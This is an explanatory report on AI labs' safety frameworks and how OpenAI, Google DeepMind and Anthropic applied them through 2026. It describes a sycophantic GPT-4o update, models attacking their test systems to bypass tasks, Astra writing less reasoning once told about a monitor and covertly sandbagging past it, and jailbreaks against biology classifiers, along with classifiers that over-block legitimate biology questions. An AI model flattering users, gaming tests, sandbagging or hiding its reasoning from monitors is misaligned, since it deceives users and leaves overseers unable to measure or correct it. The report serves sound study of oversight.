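Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group can either decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study.

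The scores guide this decision but do not settle it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the example of a biology test with 60 multiple-choice questions about practical know-how. The indicative threshold was 80%, the experts' consensus score. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused many of the questions, and counting every refusal as correct raised its score to 90%. Astra exceeded the indicative threshold on three of the four tests, so OpenAI treated it as High. Counting refusals as correct is cautious, but it gives an upper limit on the model's ability rather than a measurement of it.

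If a model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It describes the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

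The group has no veto. OpenAI's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms, choose its chair, and can make decisions without it. The framework explicitly says that the group can't "filibuster". In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute asked OpenAI to remove the leaders' power to decide without the group. Leaders may sometimes need to act quickly, but the arrangement leaves the board as the only internal check on a chief executive determined to release a model, and the framework doesn't require the board to approve each release.

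According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, the staff behind the process, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains.

### From the 2023 version to the 2025 version

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a beta, on 18 December 2023. It had four risk levels, from low to critical, and covered persuasion and model autonomy as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

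Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it wouldn't release any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it took appropriate steps to reduce the danger. Part of this apparent retreat is a change in what the labels describe. The old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, which OpenAI estimated by rerunning the capability tests on the protected model. "High" now describes what the model can do, and OpenAI assesses the safeguards separately. The company now calls the old method flawed, which seems right, because a model that has learned to refuse test questions looks harmless until someone gets past the refusals.

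OpenAI gave other practical reasons in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needed automated tests that could keep up. It also wanted to focus more sharply on the most serious risks. It didn't count persuasion among them, arguing that persuasion risks didn't fit its criteria and that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

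In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found OpenAI's argument about persuasion unconvincing. He accepted that society has to respond to persuasive AI, but not that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. He pointed to the old Critical threshold, which described content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interests. A model that could produce such content could surely do severe harm. OpenAI's argument also doesn't explain why persuasion isn't a research category, since those categories exist for risks that don't meet the five criteria.

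Another clause that drew attention lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. OpenAI reasons that its own safeguards can't prevent as much harm once a dangerous model is widely available. These conditions are better than a general right to match competitors. But being "more protective than the rival" requires little if the rival has almost no safeguards, and OpenAI itself judges the effect on overall risk.

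AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version clearly better but "totally inadequate", especially on misalignment. It praised the clearer structure and the attention to models misbehaving inside the company. It mainly objected that OpenAI promised to "sufficiently minimize" risk without saying how sure it had to be that it had done so, which made the framework a weak commitment. It also said OpenAI hadn't worked out what to do about models with Critical capabilities.

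### The GPT-4o update

Nine days after publishing the new framework, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The framework had little relevance to the update, because the changes were mainly to the model's personality and helpfulness and nobody expected them to create dangerous new abilities.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. The updated model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the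 previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The sycophancy came partly from training. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. It also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

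Nearly all the checks before the GPT-4o update's release had looked good. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, including most of those for behaviour. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and tests for deception and hallucination were used mainly to track progress. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time.

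The warning came from expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch in what OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI considered holding the update back over these concerns, but launched it because users in the trial had responded well. It later described the decision to launch as "the wrong call".

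OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said mainly that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer, had called that account "relatively thin" but was delighted with the longer second one, which he compared to a good post-mortem of a service outage. The second account is more useful to other developers because it describes the release decision as well as the fault.

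### Good scores and uneasy testers

OpenAI's mistake may have been less obvious at the time than it looks now. The company hasn't said how many testers were uneasy, or how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out to be fine. If every new version seems slightly off to somebody, a company has to overrule some testers to release anything.

Still, OpenAI gave the user trial too much weight. The trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model to get better ratings. Such a model will probably be rated well whether or not its answers are good for people. The testers' impressions were vaguer, but they were more independent evidence because they didn't come from the same source as the training signal.

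In response to the withdrawn GPT-4o update, OpenAI changed its approval rules so that problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception can block a launch. It committed to blocking releases based on indirect measurements or qualitative warnings, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

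The new rule doesn't specify how strong a warning must be to stop a launch, or who can stop it. OpenAI could respond to a tester's unease by running another test, much as the Safety Advisory Group can order a deep dive when the scores leave room for doubt. OpenAI already suspected that GPT-4o could be sycophantic, so it could have delayed the update to test for sycophancy.

Evidence that OpenAI has followed the new rules is mixed. The Astra system card reports simulated long conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, in which every reply counts towards the score. In 2025 OpenAI was still researching emotional reliance and hadn't made it part of the release process. The card also reports tests of deception, and OpenAI now has alignment tests that can block a model's use inside the company.

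None of this shows that a qualitative warning can stop a launch. The published alignment tests mostly check whether Astra respects restrictions and reports its work honestly, which has little to do with flattery. Astra was also a flagship model, and OpenAI already examined those closely in 2025, whereas the GPT-4o failure happened in a routine update. The best evidence would be another routine update that scored well but that OpenAI held back because testers didn't like it. OpenAI doesn't mention one in its accounts of Astra, although companies rarely publicise updates they never released.

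### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results.

OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. It also began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including in training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that a significant number of workloads were still paused on 18 August. Some of the slowdown came from an earlier two-week pause in part of OpenAI's training, which followed a break-in by other models to the systems of the AI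 company Hugging Face (covered in a later section).

OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but some of those flaws may have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test with 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

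The most direct evidence came from long trials on real software, in which experts supervised but weren't allowed to offer ideas. Astra broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours, though the experts found that the copy of the browser it attacked lacked some of the usual defences. Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account in 12 hours.

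Irregular, an outside security company, also found a large improvement, but its results were less alarming. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it didn't break into any fully hardened target or solve any of the seven hardest challenges. The Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, so OpenAI's rating looks cautious.

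OpenAI's framework required a halt at Critical, but OpenAI still gave Astra that rating. This partly answers Karnofsky's worry that severe consequences discourage a company from admitting that a model has crossed a threshold. However, the consequences were milder than the framework's wording suggests. OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra, and on 28 August, four days before it confirmed the rating, it restarted a large training run it had been holding back.

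OpenAI could argue that this was consistent with the framework, which requires a halt only until the company has specified good enough safeguards, and that the August requirements were that specification. But OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and when it confirmed Astra's rating, it still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI has published what it did for Astra, but no Critical standard to compare it with.

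### Why OpenAI released it

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the preliminary finding. An internal Safeguards Report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leaders' decision that the safeguards were sufficient. The public version is a summary that leaves out details an attacker could use. OpenAI argued that its own safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, both from people misusing Astra and from Astra taking harmful actions nobody had authorised. It didn't rely on the clause about rivals in *Path to Astra*.

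On misuse, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber requests written to get past its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures exclude the effect of the classifiers that also protect the public service. OpenAI also restricted the most useful abilities to approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. When asked to write a sample attack to prove that a flaw was real, Astra completed 92% of the tasks with this access and 2.4% without it.

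Four outside companies tried to jailbreak Astra and found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with attacks, and the company added protections against them. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

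To test whether models would take unauthorised actions, OpenAI gave them extremely hard hacking problems that they could bypass by attacking the surrounding test system. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, took this shortcut in more than half the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI acknowledged that this was limited evidence about other situations, so it also added a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. The monitor may miss a problem or intervene only after the harm has happened.

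Astra's reasoning is also harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack the test system, and a monitor that read only its reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI also told Astra about the monitor, Astra wrote down less reasoning and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. A monitor with access to both Astra's reasoning and its actions still caught every successful attack, so the reduced reasoning is a serious problem mainly when the actions themselves look harmless.

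Sandbagging is one such case, because a deliberately wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and hide that this was deliberate. The monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that chose to sandbag covertly. This is a problem for the whole framework, since a model that hides its abilities could be rated below a threshold it has crossed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but the institute had limited time and didn't test whether Astra could do so.

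The outside testers measured Astra's abilities and tried to defeat particular safeguards. OpenAI alone judged that the safeguards as a whole were enough. AI Lab Watch's 2025 objection still applies, because the framework doesn't say how much remaining risk is acceptable or how certain OpenAI must be.

### A framework still awaiting its update

OpenAI said on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 28 September, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and that it was still working on a framework to codify this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, explains how the company currently protects models from training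 to release, but it is not a new version of the policy.

The April 2025 version therefore appears to be the latest as of early December 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) called it the "foundation" of its approach when it published a separate framework for legal compliance. OpenAI released a Critical model three months ago, but the April 2025 version still instructs it to halt development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

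## Google DeepMind's early warnings before a threshold

A few days after the first test results, OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical, a level for which it had no published safeguards. Google DeepMind designed its Frontier Safety Framework to give itself more notice. The framework sets an early warning below each dangerous level, so that staff can start preparing safeguards before a model reaches that level.

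### How the alarm works

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) calls its main capability thresholds "critical capability levels." Without extra safeguards, a model that reaches one may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a level, the company identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need to do so. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the level if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

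An alert threshold, set somewhat below the critical level, is meant to flag that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. The company checks for both with "early warning evaluations", which test the abilities its threat models depend on.

Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model from the first section, uses a hacking test marked out of 100 and sets the critical level at 80. The developer tests every three months, and its models have been gaining 4 points a month. At that rate, a model gains 12 points between tests (4 × 3), so the developer sets the alert threshold at 68. If Heron scores 67, there is no alert, because it should reach only 79 by the next test.

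That margin stops Heron from crossing the level unnoticed, but the alert could come only about a week before the crossing. If the safeguards take four months to build, the margin has to cover those four months plus the three between tests. That is seven months of progress, or 28 points (4 × 7), so the alert threshold should be 52. A model that scored 51, just below the threshold, would score 63 at the next test, and the developer would then have a little over four months before it reached 80.

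All of this assumes steady progress. If a new training method raises Heron's score from 50 to 85 between tests, the developer gets no warning, because the first score above the alert threshold is also above the critical level. The developer can still hold back the release until the safeguards are ready, but the weights already exist and need protecting, and people inside the company may already be using the model.

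Google DeepMind says it may test more often or move its alert thresholds if progress suggests that the margin is too small. This helps when progress speeds up gradually, but tests can detect a sudden jump only after it has happened. The company also runs lighter checks on new versions after later stages of training, which should shorten the gap between tests. The only full assessment with a fixed deadline comes before a new frontier model's first external release, and the company can make an exception for low-risk releases, such as to a few trusted testers.

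When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. Most plans centre on safeguards. If the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the critical level, the plan may instead be to move the alert threshold. A company needs some way to correct a threshold that triggers too early, but version 3.1 gives no numbers for the thresholds, so an outsider can't tell whether a change is justified or just convenient for the company.

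### Four versions in two years

| Version | Published | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Critical levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Deceptive alignment; a standard procedure for deployment safeguards |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Harmful manipulation; a fuller account of risk assessment |
| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Tracked capability levels; stricter recommended security; a governance section |

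When it announced the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind (2024) promised to test models often enough to get a warning before one reached a critical capability level. It aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Version 3.1 of the framework has no such schedule. Anthropic dropped its own sixfold margin in 2024.

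Version 1.0 dealt mostly with people misusing models, so version 2.0 added the risk of deceptive alignment, where a model deliberately undermines human control while appearing to cooperate.

Version 3.0 added a critical level for models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework five months earlier. Google DeepMind calls its level exploratory and the research "nascent". Adding an exploratory level seems a better response to weak evidence than leaving the risk out. Google DeepMind (2025) also narrowed its definitions of critical levels to pick out the threats it said needed the most rigorous governance.

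The narrower definitions left less serious dangers without a threshold. Version 3.1 covers some of these with "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. One is for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Another is for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches that level when it understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out that it could significantly undermine human control.

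Version 3.1 also raised the recommended security for dangerous weapons, cyber and manipulation abilities to "Security Level 2+". This is the second of RAND's five security levels plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the tracked levels and stricter security, but called the governance section thin and said the framework still relied on internal judgement. The criticism is fair, because the section is one paragraph long and names no officer or committee, and the rest of the framework leaves decisions to "the appropriate governance function". The framework doesn't identify who responds to an alert or who could overrule them.

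### When Gemini models set off the alarm

Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind disclosed this in its June 2025 technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models, and said the model hadn't reached any critical level.

The most informative test was a set of hacking challenges covering the skills an attacker needs, such as scouting a target, building and using tools, and avoiding detection. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6 of the 12 hard ones. Older challenge sets were less useful because the model had nearly mastered some and could barely start on others. Google DeepMind concluded that later models might reach the critical level in the foreseeable future, and planned to test cyber abilities more often and speed up work on safeguards.

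In August 2025, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning before it answers, had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the model had enough technical knowledge in certain scenarios and stages to qualify. The assessment was qualitative, so it had no equivalent of Heron's 12 or 28 points. The company released the model with extra safeguards as a precaution.

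Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, reached the cyber alert threshold too. It solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges but completed none of a newer set of 13 from start to finish, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The company again judged that the model fell short of the critical level. It reached the same conclusion about Gemini 3.1 Pro in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), published in February.

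By then the early warning for cyber had been active for more than seven months. That could mean it was set well below the critical level, as an early warning should be. But a warning that is always active can't show how much closer each new model has come to that level, and the challenge sets don't measure this well either. One set was almost too easy for Gemini 3 Pro and the other was too hard, and the critical level could lie anywhere between them. Experts have to judge where it lies, under the same commercial pressure that Karnofsky described at Anthropic.

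### The late model card

Outsiders can learn about an alert only if Google publishes its results, and it was slow to do so for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model on 25 March 2025 without a model card, its version of a system card. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that this appeared to break promises Google had made to governments. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, pointed to commitments to the Biden administration in 2023 and to a later G7 code of conduct.

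Google defended itself by saying the release was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, a product director for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the company had already tested the model for safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available. That distinction makes sense for a trial with a few hundred testers, but Google had opened this model to free users of its Gemini app within days. Google's statement to Fortune also did not make clear whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

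The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release and before general availability. Kahn and Nolan, in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported that an AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome". Dataconomy reported two more criticisms. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said that so little information, published so late, made it impossible to verify whether Google was keeping its safety commitments. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, noted that Google had last published dangerous-capability results in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February.

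The first version of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised a detailed technical report once the whole 2.5 series was generally available, as well as regular, separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". By 9 May, Google DeepMind had removed the promise of separate reports from the card's introduction.

Google DeepMind published the full technical report on Gemini 2.5 in June, almost three months after releasing the model to the public. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) then rated the detail of Google DeepMind's biological and chemical testing as moderate and Anthropic's as high. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The company told Time that it was fulfilling them, and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked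 the model.

The delay matters more under this framework than under one with a single threshold. A model at an alert threshold is supposed to be safe to release, so the public has to trust that the company properly measured how far the model is from the critical threshold. For the first three weeks, the public had no document it could use to judge that measurement.

Google DeepMind did better with Gemini 3 Pro. Its *Model cards* page dates the model's card to 18 November 2025, the day the model came out, and the company published a separate framework report the same month. The report covers weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and manipulation, with an exploratory look at misalignment. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), the company promised more essential information than earlier cards had given.

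Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) is far longer. It has sections on outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and on how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks. It also covers whether the model recognises when it is being tested on weapons or deliberately does badly on those tests, which would make any alert threshold ineffective.

Google gave Argon to selected cyber defenders and partners first and delayed wider release to do more testing, as International Business Times UK's *Gemini 4 Argon Matches GPT-6 Astra on Key Benchmarks* (2026) reported on 1 October. The model card is dated 13 October, the day of the wider release.

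### Has AI sped up Google's own research?

Version 3.1 has two critical levels for AI research. A model reaches the "acceleration" level if the company's use of it to develop AI has substantially accelerated progress from historical rates. It reaches the "automation" level if it can fully do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same cost. Google DeepMind recommends RAND's third security level for acceleration and its fourth for automation, but says the whole industry must adopt the fourth.

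For most dangers, a company has to worry that an outsider will get more capability out of a model than its own testers did. Google DeepMind doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does to speed up AI research, so for that risk it also uses its own rate of progress as evidence.

In the Argon report, the company found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the research with people still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that an internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

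The index is better evidence than the 88% figure because it measures progress directly. The 88% figure measures how often people are involved rather than how much time they save. An engineer who spends five minutes correcting a change that once took a day still counts as involved.

Six weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to give a different account. He described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to design, train and debug their successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Kavukcuoglu credited the technique with both their quality and the faster schedule, but didn't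 claim that it runs without people.

Some of this is consistent with the October finding, because a lab can release models more often without its best model improving any faster, and heavy use of AI in research doesn't by itself mean faster progress. But three of the four models came out after Argon, so the October report may not reflect a recent change.

The two accounts of Argon are harder to reconcile. In October the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to computing power and investment. In November its chief, Kavukcuoglu, credited self-improvement for the quality of the series that Argon began. Both may have contributed. But in the safety report the company had to judge whether it had crossed a threshold with serious consequences for it, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining the lab's success to the *Financial Times*, and the two settings favour different emphases. The index readings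 for the later Gemini 4 models would be more informative than either explanation.

Even with those readings, it might be unclear whether a model has reached the acceleration level, because Google DeepMind, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, doesn't quantify how much faster progress must be. Its definition also requires the acceleration to have happened already, so any early warning has to come from the alert threshold, and version 3.1 doesn't specify where that threshold is.

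## Anthropic's safeguards against biological misuse

Google DeepMind sets its alerts to trigger early so that it has time to build safeguards. Anthropic gained time in 2025 by building its ASL-3 protections before it knew whether any model needed them, and it turned them on for Claude Opus 4 that May. The protections have since become cheaper and more accurate, but for eleven months the main one did not run on one access route to Claude, which about 50,000 people could use.

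### Acting without proof

The decision goes back to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model before Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it was far enough below the threshold for biological and similar weapons to need only the ordinary ASL-2 protections. But it had improved on tasks that stand in for weapons work, and Anthropic expected later models to come close to the threshold or cross it. The company decided to give its next top model ASL-3 protections even if it hadn't yet shown that they were necessary. It wanted to have the safeguards ready before its policy required them, and to start finding their faults.

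Opus 4 then did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on the stand-in tasks, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tried. None of this proved that Opus 4 could significantly help a novice make a weapon. But under the policy, Anthropic had to use the higher standard unless it had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, and it could no longer determine that for Opus 4. It still could for a sister model, Claude Sonnet 4, which stayed under ASL-2.

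This was a reasonable way to handle the doubt, partly because Anthropic could reverse it. The company said it might return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further testing showed that the extra protections weren't needed.

OpenAI also acts before it has proof that a model has crossed the threshold, as when it treated Astra as High in biology. But it leaves that judgment to its Safety Advisory Group, while Anthropic's policy made protection the default.

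### What the laboratory trial found

Anthropic didn't name the laboratory trial it had supported when it explained its rewritten policy in February 2026. It was probably the trial that *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) had reported six days earlier. Four Anthropic employees helped design and run that trial, and the Frontier Model Forum helped fund it.

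The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Participants worked alone with harmless materials on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies they needed. The staff who graded the results didn't know who had used AI.

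Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

With only nine successes, the trial couldn't have shown much, even though the result looks like AI gave no help at all. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

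The partial results were more favourable to AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an analysis they added afterwards, they pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have been anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial help.

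Results from computer-based tests look very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Laboratory work evidently takes more than knowing the answer. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video makes it easier to learn what healthy cells look like. Users may also have got less out of the models than they could have, since two in five never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

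Opus 4 was one of the models in the trial, so the results bear directly on Anthropic's decision. They suggest that Opus 4 probably didn't transform what novices could do, and that the new protections may have come earlier than necessary. But Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case, and models soon became more capable. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) described Claude Fable 5 as able to give a malicious user significant help. A company that had waited for that finding would have had to build its classifiers quickly, without a year of practice.

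### The layers

Anthropic designed the safeguards to stop someone with basic technical training who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. The biosecurity experts it consulted, including some at Deloitte and the nonprofit SecureBio, thought most of the danger came from this kind of sustained help. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) therefore concentrates on "universal" jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject. A jailbreak that gets one answer and then fails is much less useful to someone who needs dozens.

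The main safeguard is a set of classifiers that screen users' requests and Claude's answers, and can stop an answer as Claude writes it. To train them, Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that sorts uses into those that are prohibited, those that are clearly permissible, and those that are permissible but close to dangerous ones. AI models then generated training examples of each kind. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

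Anthropic has other safeguards to find what the classifiers miss. Slower, more powerful monitors check conversations afterwards. A bug bounty pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic calculated that a skilled tester who needed 50 hours to find a top-quality jailbreak would earn $520 an hour. Threat-intelligence firms watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and for stolen keys, the codes that let software use Claude.

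Some scientists have good reasons to ask questions that the classifiers would block. Anthropic vets these customers by hand and can exempt them from some blocks, but it continues to monitor them and can restore the blocks. To protect the model weights from criminals and other non-state groups, Anthropic requires two people to authorise certain actions and limits how fast data can leave its systems.

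The work required people from many parts of the company, but most of the jobs Karnofsky described, such as dealing with blocked customers, concern the customer-facing service. That may help explain what went wrong outside that service.

### How well the classifiers work

Anthropic's largest public test challenged people to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, which an earlier version of its classifiers guarded against. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got past them on all eight, taking about 50 hours each on average. On seven of the eight questions, successful attempts produced less detailed answers than an unguarded model did.

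Anthropic never released the version that produced these encouraging results. It warned that the classifiers it planned to launch might be easier to beat because they were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic tested these classifiers on about 10,000 attacks that combined harmful biology questions with known jailbreaks, and they blocked 99.7%. They also blocked 98.3% of the more successful attacks from an earlier bug bounty, compared with 93.1% for the previous system. Both tests used attacks that Anthropic already knew about, and a new attack could succeed more often.

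Anthropic responded to new attacks by quickly repairing its classifiers. In one experiment, it took known jailbreaks, had a model write many variations, and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took less than an hour and testing took another one or two, although putting the new classifier into service could take days. The repair also increased the share of questions wrongly blocked in a set of advanced biology problems from 17.9% to 21.5%.

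Anthropic estimated that, even with fast repairs, a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on up to one day in every five to ten (36 to 73 days a year). A novice who needed help for weeks would keep losing access to it, but this argument depends on the assumption that a novice would need that long. Anthropic acknowledged that it had less protection against someone who needed only a few answers.

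Anthropic's newest published figures come from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a January 2026 paper. In the updated system, a check that takes very little compute runs on every exchange, and a larger classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 forms the second stage. Testers found no universal jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight target questions in even half the detail of an unguarded model. The paper gives a computing overhead of 3.5% relative to the previous system, so this figure isn't the share that classifiers add to the compute needed to run Claude.

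The system refused 0.05% of real traffic, or one request in 2,000. That is a small burden on customers as a whole, but it could be a larger one for the few who are biologists. If 1% of requests concerned biology and all the refusals fell among them, the system would refuse 5% of biology requests, or about one a day for a biologist who asks 20 questions daily.

After reading Anthropic's August 2026 report, Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the UK AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources. Under its roadmap, Anthropic measures its own jailbreak search against its bug bounty, so the search could beat the bounty and still be worse than the institute's.

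Anthropic says some other companies have adopted similar classifiers for biological weapons, but it doesn't name them or compare results. Even comparing block rates from two companies, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, wouldn't show whose protection is stronger, because each company writes its own test questions and decides what counts as a dangerous answer.

### Making room for biologists

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions. A less capable model answered the blocked questions instead. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but thought the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier.

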